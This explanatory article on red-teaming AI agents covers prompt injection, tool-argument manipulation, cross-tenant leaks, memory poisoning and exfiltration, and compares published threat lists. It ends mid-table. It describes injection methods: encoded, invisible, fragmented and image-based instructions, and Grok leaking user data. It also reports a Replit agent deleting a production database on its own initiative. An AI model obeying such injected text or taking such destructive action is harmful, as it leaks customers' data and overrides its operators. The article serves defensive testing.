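# Threat categories for red-teaming AI agents: encoded inputs, tool arguments, combined actions, tenant boundaries, memory and data exfiltration

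## How tool-using agents work and what a threat model specifies

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model picks an action, such as searching a mailbox or querying a database. The program carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next action until the task ends. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and work through email, and in all of these jobs the model reads text that strangers wrote. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find failures before someone hostile does. Testers repeatedly use the same kinds of attack on agents. They disguise inputs, manipulate the values in tool calls, chain harmless steps into a harmful result, reach from one customer's data into another's, plant false memories, and leak data through links or messages.

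A made-up but ordinary case illustrates all of these. An account manager at a software company looks after 12 customer organisations with help from an AI support agent. The agent can read support tickets, look up customer records, send email and keep notes in memory from one day to the next. Each of the 12 is a tenant, meaning a customer organisation that shares the software with others but whose data must stay separate from theirs. The agent uses the manager's credential, which opens the records of all 12. Everything a credential can reach is its entitlement, and here the entitlement is about twelve times what any single ticket needs.

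### The loop, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They apply to the support agent with little change.

The manager first asks the agent to deal with the morning's tickets. The program then assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools and some facts about the working environment, with the request at the end. In Codex, every item in the initial prompt has a role that marks how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

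All of this sits in the context window, which is all the text and images the model can read at one step, from both trusted and untrusted sources. Engineers often use the term for a size limit, the number of tokens (word fragments) a model can handle at once, but in security work it is more useful to think of the contents.

The model then produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function. The model fills in the function's arguments, which might be a customer number for the record lookup, or an address, a subject and a body for email. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, a paper on keeping tenants' data apart, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) emphasize that the model samples these values from a probability distribution. The user does not choose them directly, and no ordinary program works them out from the user's identity. The distribution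 depends on everything in the context window, so a sentence in a ticket can, in principle, change the address on an email.

Next the program runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which saves a lot of computation but also keeps text from the third tool result in the prompt at the thirtieth. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in one turn. When the context window is nearly full, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items. A tester has to find out whether planted text survives that shortening.

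A new session normally starts with an empty context window, so an agent needs stored memory to carry information over from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that the model can create, read, edit and delete. The model requests each operation, and the surrounding application performs it. When a developer enables the tool, Anthropic's interface adds to the system prompt an instruction to view the memory directory before doing anything else. A note that the support agent saved last Tuesday is therefore among the first things it reads today, regardless of who supplied the text.

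### How the tools plug in

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools and data sources to agents. Anthropic proposed it in November 2024. By July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the design into a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user works in. It keeps the full conversation, coordinates the model and enforces permissions. Servers offer the tools, so the support agent might have one server for tickets, one for customer records and one for mail. The host creates one client for each server to handle communication between them. Each client requests a list of tools from its server and receives each tool's name, description and schema of expected arguments.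 The model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server, and the result goes back to the model.

Under this design, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects against a server that tries to collect data it shouldn't have, but much less against hostile text, because the host gathers results from all the servers into one context window. The ticket server cannot contact the mail server, but text in a ticket can still influence what the model asks the mail server to do.

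### One channel for instructions and data

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that the model treats as an instruction. It is direct when the attacker types it to the agent, and indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads. In the example, only the account manager talks to the agent, so a direct attack would have to come through the manager or the manager's account. Anyone who can open a ticket can try an indirect attack.

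Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for language models. Parameterised queries let programmers separate commands from stored values, so the database engine never interprets what a visitor types as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from a single run of text. If an applicant hides a line in a CV addressed to the recruiter's screening model, the model reads it as part of the same text as the recruiter's instructions.

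Codex ranks text by role, with system text above user text, and developers train models to respect such rankings. David C lists this training, along with marking outside content as data, among several techniques that can lower the odds of a successful injection. But these techniques add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make. Baig and colleagues go further and say that a defensive instruction competes with attacker text on "equal footing". That seems too strong as a description of trained models, though it is a sensible assumption for someone designing the system around one. David C similarly advises assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what they can do.

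### The confused deputy

How much an injection can do depends on whose authority the agent carries. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account, a "nearly true story" from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

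The compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and Hardy says it had no way to keep them apart. Nobody had broken a rule or stolen a password. A program is a confused deputy when someone induces it to use its legitimate authority for something they have no authority to do themselves. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

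The support agent is in the compiler's position because it handles a stranger's ticket with the manager's authority. Baig and colleagues call such an agent a "stochastic deputy". It holds more authority than the request needs, and its case is worse than the compiler's because its choice of actions can vary from run to run and it receives instructions and data over one channel. The capability remedy assumes that a deputy can tell which party an instruction comes from. David C similarly calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and repeats a rule of thumb from an online discussion that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, a support agent serving twelve customers would lose access to the other eleven customers' data when it opened a ticket from one of them.

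### Five fields for describing a test

A threat model is a written statement of what the attacker can do and what must stay true whatever the attacker does. Baig and colleagues give a full threat model for their tool server. In their model, the attacker can put any text into the context window, send forged requests to the server, log in with a valid low-privilege account and read everything that comes back to the agent. The attacker cannot forge the identity provider's signatures, obtain database credentials, run code on the server or change its source. The paper also names the layer that would have to fail for each attack to succeed.

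A single test needs only five fields to be comparable with others. Published taxonomies of agent threats use different headings, but most of their content fits these five fields.

The attacker's access is what they hold before the test begins, such as the right to open a ticket, an ordinary account or control of a tool server. The entry point is where the attacker's content gets into the context window. One kind of access can allow several entry points. Someone who can open tickets might enter through the subject line, the body, an attachment or the sender's name, and a filter may cover one of these but miss another. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sorts an agent's exchanges into those with users, with other agents and with its environment. These categories can serve as a checklist for entry points.

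The boundary is the separation the system must maintain, for instance between two tenants or between today's session and tomorrow's. The forbidden outcome is the event that counts as failure, and it should be concrete enough that two people reading the same records would agree on whether it happened. "The agent was manipulated" is too vague to meet that standard. An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the forbidden outcome occurred, so a vague definition makes the rate unreliable. The check is the comparison or log search that detects the outcome, and without one, testers tend to score the agent's own account of what it did.

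To illustrate the fields, in one example ticket a contact at a haulage firm, one of the 12 customers, writes that an invoice seems too high and attaches the earlier correspondence. The manager would skim it in half a minute, but the agent reads the whole attachment, including the test content that the tester has placed at the end.

| Field | Entry for the invoice ticket |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Can open tickets as a contact of the haulage firm and read the replies; has no login to the agent and no access to its tools or memory |
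| Entry point | The attachment, which reaches the context window as a result from the ticket-reading tool |
| Boundary at stake | The line between the haulage firm's records and those of the other 11 organisations |
| Forbidden outcome | An email leaves the system for the haulage firm, or for any outside address, with data from one of the other 11 |
| Check | The tester puts a unique dummy value in a record of each of the other 11 beforehand, searches all outgoing email for those values, and lists every record lookup in the session |

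The check has two parts because a search for exact values misses data that the model has reworded. The list of lookups catches an earlier step, when the agent opens another customer's file, which an invoice query from a haulage firm gives it no reason to do. The tester must decide before the test whether such a lookup counts as a failure or only as a warning. The tester should also run the same ticket with a clean attachment, because otherwise an agent that mixes up customers without being attacked will look like it fell for an attack.

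The choice of boundary determines what counts as a failure. Baig and colleagues' main security goal is that no sequence of tool calls returns rows outside the credential's entitlement. By that standard, the agent in the invoice test could read all 12 customers' files without a violation, because the manager is allowed to see them all. Baig and colleagues acknowledge this and treat which tenant an agent may act for in a given session as a separate question. A vendor could therefore truthfully report a perfect result on the entitlement boundary even if the haulage firm received a competitor's prices.

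### Testing the model and testing the system

The easiest way to run the invoice test is to leave out the company. A tester gives a model the prompt, some simulated tools and the doctored attachment, and records whether it requests the wrong record or drafts the wrong email. This measures how the model tends to behave. It is useful for comparing models and for repeating a test many times, which matters because the output varies. Baig and colleagues point out that passing any number of trials only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. A hundred independent runs without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 3%.

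In the deployed system, a bad tool call is only a request, and the software around the model can refuse it. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how an agent's developer can approve some tools in advance, block others, or insert code that inspects, alters or stops a call before it runs. So a model that does badly in the simulated test may do no harm in a tightly configured product. But when a call is refused, the model gets the refusal back as a tool result and typically tries another approach, so a test that stops at the first refusal would miss any later attempts.

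A model with excellent scores may also sit in a system with a gap that no simulated test contains. For example, Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, but Bolin states that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. A good result with the shell tool therefore doesn't show whether those other tools are safe. Servers also attach labels such as "read-only" to their tools. In a March 2026 post, the protocol's maintainers stress that these labels are hints, since an untrusted server can claim that a tool is read-only and delete files with it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They add that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself, because the risk depends on what else the session has available. Assessing that risk requires examining the real combination of tools and permissions.

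Anthropic's memory documentation makes the same distinction between the model and the system around it. It says that Claude usually refuses to write sensitive information into memory files, and that developers who want a stronger guarantee should have their own code strip such data before saving. That code needs its own test, because testing whether Claude refuses measures only the model's behavior.

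The interface is part of the system too. Model Context Protocol (2025) requires hosts to obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool, while Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. Products differ in how far they follow this. According to the maintainers' post on labels, developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing. For the invoice ticket, it matters a great deal whether the manager sees the finished email, sees only an "approve" button, or is unavailable.

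The fifth field can't be filled in without logs. David C suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. Failed calls deserve attention because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, and the early ones leave traces. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a slide deck from the OWASP security project, advises logging with provenance, a record of where things came from. In the invoice test, that would let an investigator trace a wrong email back to the attachment. If the company logs only that an email was sent, not its contents, an investigator can't tell from the logs whether it was a leak or an ordinary reply about an invoice.

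## Published lists of agent threats and how they correspond

A tester can use the five fields to describe a single test, but not to decide which tests to run. Someone who has never heard of memory poisoning won't write a test for it. Since spring 2025, several organisations have published lists of agent threats that can help. The lists overlap a good deal, but they are harder to compare than their similar headings suggest, because one consists of tests, another of risks and a third of ways of failing.

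### Three lists made in different ways

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* on 28 May 2025 for penetration testers and agent developers. The guide has twelve threat categories, each with test requirements, numbered sub-tests and steps to carry out. According to *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, an unofficial summary, testers working on "Agent Authorization and Control Hijacking" try to take control of the agent and escalate its permissions, and also check whether the audit trail is complete. An agent with incomplete logs could therefore fail part of this category without being attacked. The second category, "Checker-Out-of-the-Loop", covers ways to bypass the safety checks or human reviewers that should intervene in sensitive actions. OODA Loop's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* mentions hallucination exploitation, memory corruption and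 orchestration abuse among the other categories.

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. A review board with members from bodies such as NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute then evaluated it. The ten risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, defines each one and gives an example.

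Some OWASP entries don't require an attacker. The example for rogue agents is a coding agent at the software company Replit that invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. The list is limited to ten entries by design, so it may omit serious threats.

Microsoft's list is a taxonomy of failure modes, or ways a system can go wrong. For the first version, in April 2025, Microsoft catalogued failures its red team had found in the company's own agents, asked teams across the company to refine the results, and interviewed outside practitioners. It separated security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society, such as when an agent serves some users worse than others without being told to. It also separated failures unique to agents from older ones that agents make more likely or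 more damaging.

Microsoft added seven categories to its taxonomy of agent failure modes in June 2026. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* attributes the revision partly to twelve months of red-team engagements and partly to changes in the products. Companies had begun to deploy computer-use agents, which operate a screen as a person would. In 2025, researchers and vendors published 99 CVEs, or catalogued security flaws, for MCP-related software. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, had 336 malicious plugins in its marketplace, including credential stealers disguised as trading bots.

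Two of the new categories involve outside components. In a supply chain compromise, a plugin or tool server brings in natural-language instructions that change the agent's behavior without altering any code. MCP and plugin abuse covers weaknesses in the protocols, such as a malicious server that overrides the behavior of trusted ones. In goal hijacking, instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different goal. Inter-agent trust escalation happens when a compromised agent claims permissions it doesn't have and the agent assigning the work doesn't check them. The remaining three are visual attacks on computer-use agents, session context contamination (data planted early in a session that biases later steps) and capability disclosure, in which an agent reveals details of how it is built, such as its tool names or its rules for requesting human approval.

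Capability disclosure is mostly a minor problem for a simple chatbot, but Microsoft's red team found that many of its most damaging attacks on agents depended on first learning details of the agent's capabilities. It often got these details by asking the agent. The team also reports that bypassed approvals were the failure it exploited most consistently, and that injection through outside content and memory poisoning were frequent and often combined.

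Microsoft gives these frequencies only as "high" or "very high", without the number of engagements or attempts, so outsiders can't calculate attack success rates from them. Testers with limited time would also want to know which of the first version's predictions the year's findings falsified, but Microsoft says only that some were.

These lists are not independent. Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's first taxonomy, sits on OWASP's review board for the agentic list, and according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, its red team helped shape that list. The Cloud Security Alliance drew on OWASP's earlier AI Exchange for its guide, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Offers Playbook for Red Teaming Agentic AI Systems* (2025), and later took part in OWASP's public consultation. All three lists include memory poisoning, for example, but this agreement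 is weaker evidence than the same finding from three separate investigations would have been.

### MITRE ATLAS and the joint government guidance

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue organised around what attackers do. It grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations drew up in 2020. ATLAS follows the model of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for conventional computer intrusions. It lists tactics (an attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (the ways of achieving them). The invoice ticket would probably need several ATLAS entries in a row, for getting text into the agent, inducing the lookup and sending the data out. This kind of catalogue is therefore well suited to describing an incident from start to finish, but less useful as a short list of threats.

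Governments have also published advice. On 30 April 2026, NSA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, and CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, circulated it the next day. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* credits six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance covers threats to agents, vulnerabilities within them and risks from their behavior. These include risks that arise through components, integrations and later uses of an agent's output. The guidance is mainly for organisations adopting agents and sets out good practice for securing them, unlike the Cloud Security Alliance's guide, which gives procedures for attacking them.

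### How the lists match the six families of attack

The table matches the six kinds of attack from the support-agent example to the closest entries in the three lists of agent threats. "In part" means that an entry covers only some attacks of that kind, or covers them as one case of something broader. The last column shows what no entry covers by name. The table omits ATLAS because each kind of attack would map to many of its techniques, and it omits the joint guidance because that is advice on adoption.

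| Family | Cloud Security Alliance | OWASP agentic list | Microsoft | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, fragmented and multimodal inputs | Goal manipulation, in part | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack, in part | Visual attacks on computer-use agents; cross-domain prompt injection, in part | Encoded or split-up text |
| Manipulated tool arguments | Authorization and control hijacking, in part | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | MCP and plugin abuse, in part | Arguments as distinct from the choice of tool |
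| Permitted actions combined into a prohibited outcome | Checker-out-of-the-loop, in part | ASI02, in part; ASI08 Cascading Failures, in part | Session context contamination and human-in-the-loop bypass, both in part | The combination itself |
| Privilege escalation and cross-tenant access | Authorization and control hijacking | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Inter-agent trust escalation, in part | The line between tenants |
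| Memory poisoning | Memory corruption | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Memory poisoning | None |
| Data exfiltration | No category by name | An effect under ASI01, ASI02 and ASI04 | Capability disclosure, in part | Exfiltration channels |

Only memory poisoning has a clear match in all three lists. The lack of an entry on tenant boundaries matters most for the support agent, because the entries on privilege don't prompt its owner to test the boundary between tenants separately from the manager's entitlement. Exfiltration is missing because OWASP and Microsoft, though they discuss it often, treat it as a result of other failures, so neither list prompts a tester to check each route by which data could leave.

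OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models fills some of these gaps. Invicti, a security vendor, quotes the list at length in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and reports that the prompt injection entry now includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video. The entry on improper output handling now includes programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a model's output, which can leak data. OWASP intends this list for models used as components inside an application and the agentic list for models that act. OWASP says neither list is complete alone, so the support agent's owner would need both.

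### Sixteen frameworks scored against 193 threats

In March 2026, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty scored sixteen security frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. Their paper, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, responds to a request for information from NIST.

The authors began with an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. They then prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each component and connection and explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single models. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the authors revised or removed those that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. The final taxonomy has 193 main items in nine categories, and the authors scored every framework on every item using a three-point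 scale.

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the group behind the agentic Top 10, had the highest coverage of the sixteen frameworks, at 65.3%. A generative AI toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office ranked first on the development and operation of systems. Across all sixteen frameworks, the categories with the lowest mean scores were non-determinism (1.231) and data leakage (1.340). Five threats were not covered by any framework. The low score for data leakage is consistent with the gap in the table, though the two comparisons count different things.

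OWASP's 65.3% is probably its average score on a scale from 1 to 3, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. The reported averages fit such a scale, and 65.3% of 3 is 1.96, just below the average of 2 that Nguyen and colleagues treat as the minimum to expect. This would explain why they also report that no framework achieved majority coverage of any single category, which seems impossible if OWASP covers nearly two-thirds of the threats. On this scale, a framework with no relevant content would still score 33%. If 0% stood for no coverage and 100% for full coverage, OWASP's result would be about 48%.

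Nguyen and colleagues' choice of threats also affects the scores. They told the model to avoid risks that NIST and others had already documented, so a framework that is strongest on those older risks would get little credit for them. Some items are close to duplicates. Two describe inline suggestions that run tools without showing the user, and several more concern screens that hide how many tools an action will use. A framework that neglects approval screen design would lose marks repeatedly for what is arguably one omission. The researchers describe the last phase, a literature search for each threat, as still in progress. Because the study relies so heavily on generated candidates and one reported reviewer, it is more useful for finding neglected topics than for ranking frameworks.

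### Expert votes and recorded incidents

The Top 10 lists depend largely on experts' judgment of which threats matter most, and that judgment can be wrong. OWASP checked for this in the 2026 edition of its list for language-model applications, published in August. In the announcement (OWASP, 2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, describes testing the community's expertise "against thousands of real-world incidents" and using the evidence to sharpen its priorities.

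According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers to read them, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Invicti reports that the final ranking gave three-quarters of the weight to the expert vote and one-quarter to the incidents.

The votes largely matched the incidents for sensitive information disclosure, which stayed second, and for excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job needs, as with the support agent.

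The expert ranking and the incident counts differed most visibly on prompt injection. Experts ranked it first for the third edition running, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti goes further and concludes that the low count means the defences are working.

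That may be partly right, but the incident data can't show it. A company whose private agent leaks a file after reading a hostile email has no particular reason to report this to a vulnerability database, and may never learn what caused the leak. Classification may also be a cause, because an injection that leads to a leak isn't counted as an injection if a classifier files the incident under information disclosure. To separate these explanations, OWASP would need to know how many attacks were attempted against systems with and without strong defences, which public incident records seldom include.

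Misinformation showed the opposite pattern. Experts voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, a gap Invicti describes as the widest on the list. OWASP's explanation is that a model's confident wrong answer can now trigger a tool call. Wrong answers may also be easier to notice and report than hidden instructions, in which case the incident data would exaggerate the difference. Because incidents carried only a quarter of the weight, misinformation rose two places, from ninth to seventh.

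Misinformation often involves no attacker. A support agent can cause harm by inventing an unpaid invoice and emailing the customer about it, even if no one has tampered with a ticket. A red team that tests only attacks would miss this kind of failure, which the clean version of the invoice test would catch.

### One attack under several headings

These lists arguably mix up how an attack gets in, how it works and what damage it does. As a result, the one attachment in the invoice ticket can produce up to five findings under OWASP's agentic list. Its hidden text changes what the agent is trying to do (ASI01). The agent then uses its legitimate email tool to cause harm (ASI02), and it can reach the other customers' records because it has more authority than the ticket requires (ASI03). If it also saves a note that changes tomorrow's replies, ASI06 applies. If the manager approves the email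 because the agent's summary sounded reasonable, ASI09, the entry on misplaced human trust, also applies.

OWASP's examples overlap in the same way. In Sotiropoulos's slides, the example for ASI09 is a fraudulent payment that a person approves after a poisoned memory entry has corrupted the agent's checks, so it fits equally well under ASI06. The slides also explain cascading failures in almost the same words as memory poisoning, though that could be a copying error.

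Microsoft acknowledges that the first version of its taxonomy did not sufficiently distinguish how an attacker compromises an agent from the aim of redirecting its goal, and it added goal hijacking for this reason. But the new categories are still defined by different criteria. Visual attacks are defined by where the content enters, goal hijacking by what the attacker wants, and capability disclosure by what the agent gives away. A tool description with hidden instructions could count as either supply chain compromise or plugin abuse.

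*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, also concludes that sorting threats along one dimension can hide the path of an attack. Its example is hostile content that arrives through a tool, distorts the model's reasoning, stays in memory and later causes an unauthorised action. The paper proposes labelling each threat by the part of the system affected, the boundary crossed, the security property violated and the kind of agent on which researchers have tested it, with several labels allowed under each. This is close to the five fields for a single test, and it would describe the invoice ticket better than any one ASI number. But the labels deliberately leave out the order of events, so someone still has to record the attack's path separately.

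Defenders of the lists can reply that the entries need not be mutually exclusive. Microsoft calls its taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and advises builders to ask, for each category, whether it could happen in their system and whether they would detect it. At least for planning tests, the gaps in the table are a bigger problem than the duplicates, because a team that considers the same attack under two headings only wastes an hour, while a team whose list omits tenants may entirely miss attacks that cross tenant boundaries.

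The overlap is a bigger problem when teams count findings, because their totals can't be compared if one team files the invoice ticket under ASI01 and another files it under all five entries. Ticking off an entry after one failed attack is also risky. An agent that resists goal hijacking through an attachment may not resist the same attempt through a calendar invitation. Baek and colleagues add that people have described a much wider range of threats than they have tested. In the 22 red-teaming studies that Baek and colleagues examined closely, the evidence was concentrated on attacks through prompts, memory and tools, mostly against single agents.

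The other defence of the lists is that they give people a common vocabulary. Michael Bargury, whose security company Zenity took part in OWASP's work, praised the agentic list for creating "a shared language of the major risks". This helps when a tester has to explain a finding to a developer or a customer. But the vocabulary is not very stable yet. Sotiropoulos's slides, made a month after the agentic list came out, use both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Agent Behavior Hijack" for ASI01. In the list for language-model applications, LLM07 meant system prompt leakage in 2025 and means misinformation in 2026, so a finding tagged "LLM07" without a year could refer to either.

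## Encoded, fragmented and multimodal inputs

None of the three lists has an entry for encoded or split-up text, although either can carry an instruction past a check that would have caught it in plain form. This happens because the check and the model can receive different versions of the same input. A filter scans the incoming content and a person may look at it on a screen, but the model receives it as tokens or as an image that software has already resized. The attacker wants the instruction to appear only in the model's version.

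Even an ordinary attachment can be read in several forms. When the haulage firm's file arrives, a filter might check text extracted from it, while the account manager sees the page on the screen. The model might get the extracted text, images of the pages, or both. If these forms differ, the instruction can reach the model without being caught, even when the filter works correctly and the manager reads the page carefully.

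The table describes the mismatch for six classes of input. The last three are multimodal, meaning they involve media other than text, here images.

| Class of input | What the filter sees | What the model receives | Where the mismatch arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in another encoding or language | Wording it can't interpret | Text it can translate or decode, sometimes with a tool | The filter doesn't decode what it scans |
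| Text invisible to people | The hidden text, if it looks for it | The hidden text along with the rest | The display shows the reviewer nothing |
| An instruction in pieces | One incomplete piece at a time | All the pieces in one context window | The filter checks each field or document separately |
| Text inside an image | No text at all, if it scans only text | Words it can read in the picture | The filter doesn't read images |
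| An image that changes when resized | The full-size image | A smaller copy with different content | Software resizes the image after the check |
| Screen content aimed at agents | A screenshot with an ordinary-looking notice | The same screenshot, sometimes with a list of page elements | A button's real destination is only in the page's code |

### Encoded and invisible text

A filter that looks for suspicious English wording may miss the same wording in another language or in an encoding that replaces letters with other symbols, though a capable model can often read both. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), a security company's account of an attack on a chatbot, cites earlier research in which models decoded simple ciphers without running code. An agent that can run code can also decode text that the model couldn't decode unaided. The instruction then becomes readable only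 after the filter has run, and it reaches the model as output from the agent's own tool.

Other attacks hide text from people but leave it readable to software. An August 2026 story in Techdirt's *prompt injection* archive describes a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid instructions for AI tools in court filings, and hid more after someone noticed. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, had described the risk a year earlier. A summarising tool reads a document's full text layer, including white text on a white background, while the judge reads only the visible text. Lawyers who tried this found that some models flagged the hidden text and others did not.

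Some characters are invisible whatever the colour of the page. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) describes characters that normally change the look of the character before them but have no visible effect after an ordinary letter, although the model still receives them as tokens. In *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), researchers tested whether five frontier models would follow instructions written in invisible characters, with a graded series of hints. They counted harmless instructions as well as harmful ones, so a high score would mean that hidden text can influence a model, but not necessarily that the model would do damage.

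### Grok and the leaked chat histories

In August 2026, Adversa AI disclosed an encoded-input attack on xAI's live Grok chatbot. When a user asked Grok to summarise a web page that contained encrypted instructions, Grok sent the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation, without the user clicking anything or seeing a warning.

Adversa AI had reported the attack to xAI on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no specifics and no timeline for a fix, and it did not reply to further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August. Adversa AI published its account the next day and withheld the attack text.

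Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026), published the same day, also reports that Grok was still leaking data at the time. On 25 August, Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) reported that xAI had still taken no action. But the press accounts rely on research by Adversa AI, which sells a product that it says stops this kind of attack. Adversa AI's demonstration is good evidence that the leak could happen in the real product, but the company gives no success rate for Grok, so it is unclear how often an attacker would succeed.

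Google's Gemini fared somewhat better. Adversa AI used the same technique to make it produce content it normally refuses, but the success rate had fallen sharply by August. Adversa AI couldn't tell whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both.

### An instruction in pieces

A filter that checks emails, comments and files one at a time can miss an instruction that no single item contains. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, tested this kind of attack on seven models working with email, GitHub and Slack. They split each forbidden instruction into fragments and rejected any version in which one fragment gave the whole instruction. An automated search then revised the fragments based on how the agent responded. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the forbidden action, such as sending protected information to an outsider.

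The attack that split the instruction had an average success rate of 61.4%, compared with 32.8% for an attack that used the same kind of search but kept the instruction whole. The split version did better on all seven models. However, the researchers also surrounded the fragments with thousands of tokens of filler, which the comparison attack lacked, so the gap of almost 29 points reflects both the splitting and the filler. In further tests, Lee and colleagues found that the strongest attacks combined fragments in a long text with the automated search.

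They also let the attacker's search run the target agent repeatedly and see every tool call, whereas a contact at the haulage firm sees only the replies to tickets. Someone who bought the same support product and set up a copy could come closer to the test conditions.

The attack also worked when the fragments came from separate tool outputs. In the support agent, the ticket, its attachment and the customer record might all arrive this way, and a filter on each tool would see only part of the instruction. (An attacker can also split the harmful task itself into steps that are each permitted, which is a separate problem.)

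### Pictures that carry instructions

A filter that scans only text will miss a sentence in a photograph, but a model that accepts images can read it. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a security researcher's blog post, describes an earlier case in which Grok followed instructions in an image and leaked data about the user. The researcher reproduced the leak with three volunteers. xAI closed the report, saying the flaw had no practical impact.

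Resizing makes images harder to check. Software often shrinks large images to save computation before passing them to a model, and shrinking blends neighbouring pixels. An attacker can prepare an image that looks ordinary at full size but contains readable words in the smaller copy. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) used feedback from the target model to refine such images and reached a success rate of 84.5%, compared with an average of 32.1% for fixed images. They tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash.

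*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the hidden content must be absent from a model's description of the full-size image and present in its description of the smaller one. But the test compares only the model's descriptions, and the researchers don't claim that a person would fail to notice anything odd. A model may also describe an instruction without obeying it.

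Attackers can also tune a patch of an image to a particular model. *AgentHijack* (2026) tested this on isolated machines against agents that operate a desktop computer. Some patches led to real effects, but the attacker had to train the patch for both the specific model and the software that turns its output into actions. The paper rejects the conclusion that "any image patch can attack any agent".

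### Screens as input

Computer-use agents work from screenshots, so anything on the screen becomes input. Microsoft's examples of visual attacks on these agents include text too small for people to read and interface elements outside the visible part of the window. Many published tests use text that anyone could read, because the person who delegated the task isn't watching.

In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) built 306 test cases on copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. Each case pairs a harmless request, such as finding the cheapest pair of glasses, with a visible message that asks for something harmful. They tested two agents that controlled a whole computer and six that worked only in a browser, running each agent three times. Three language models judged each run by majority vote, and their verdicts on whether the harmful task was complete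 matched human labels 95% of the time.

The success rates for four of the eight agents, in per cent, were:

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, whole computer | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
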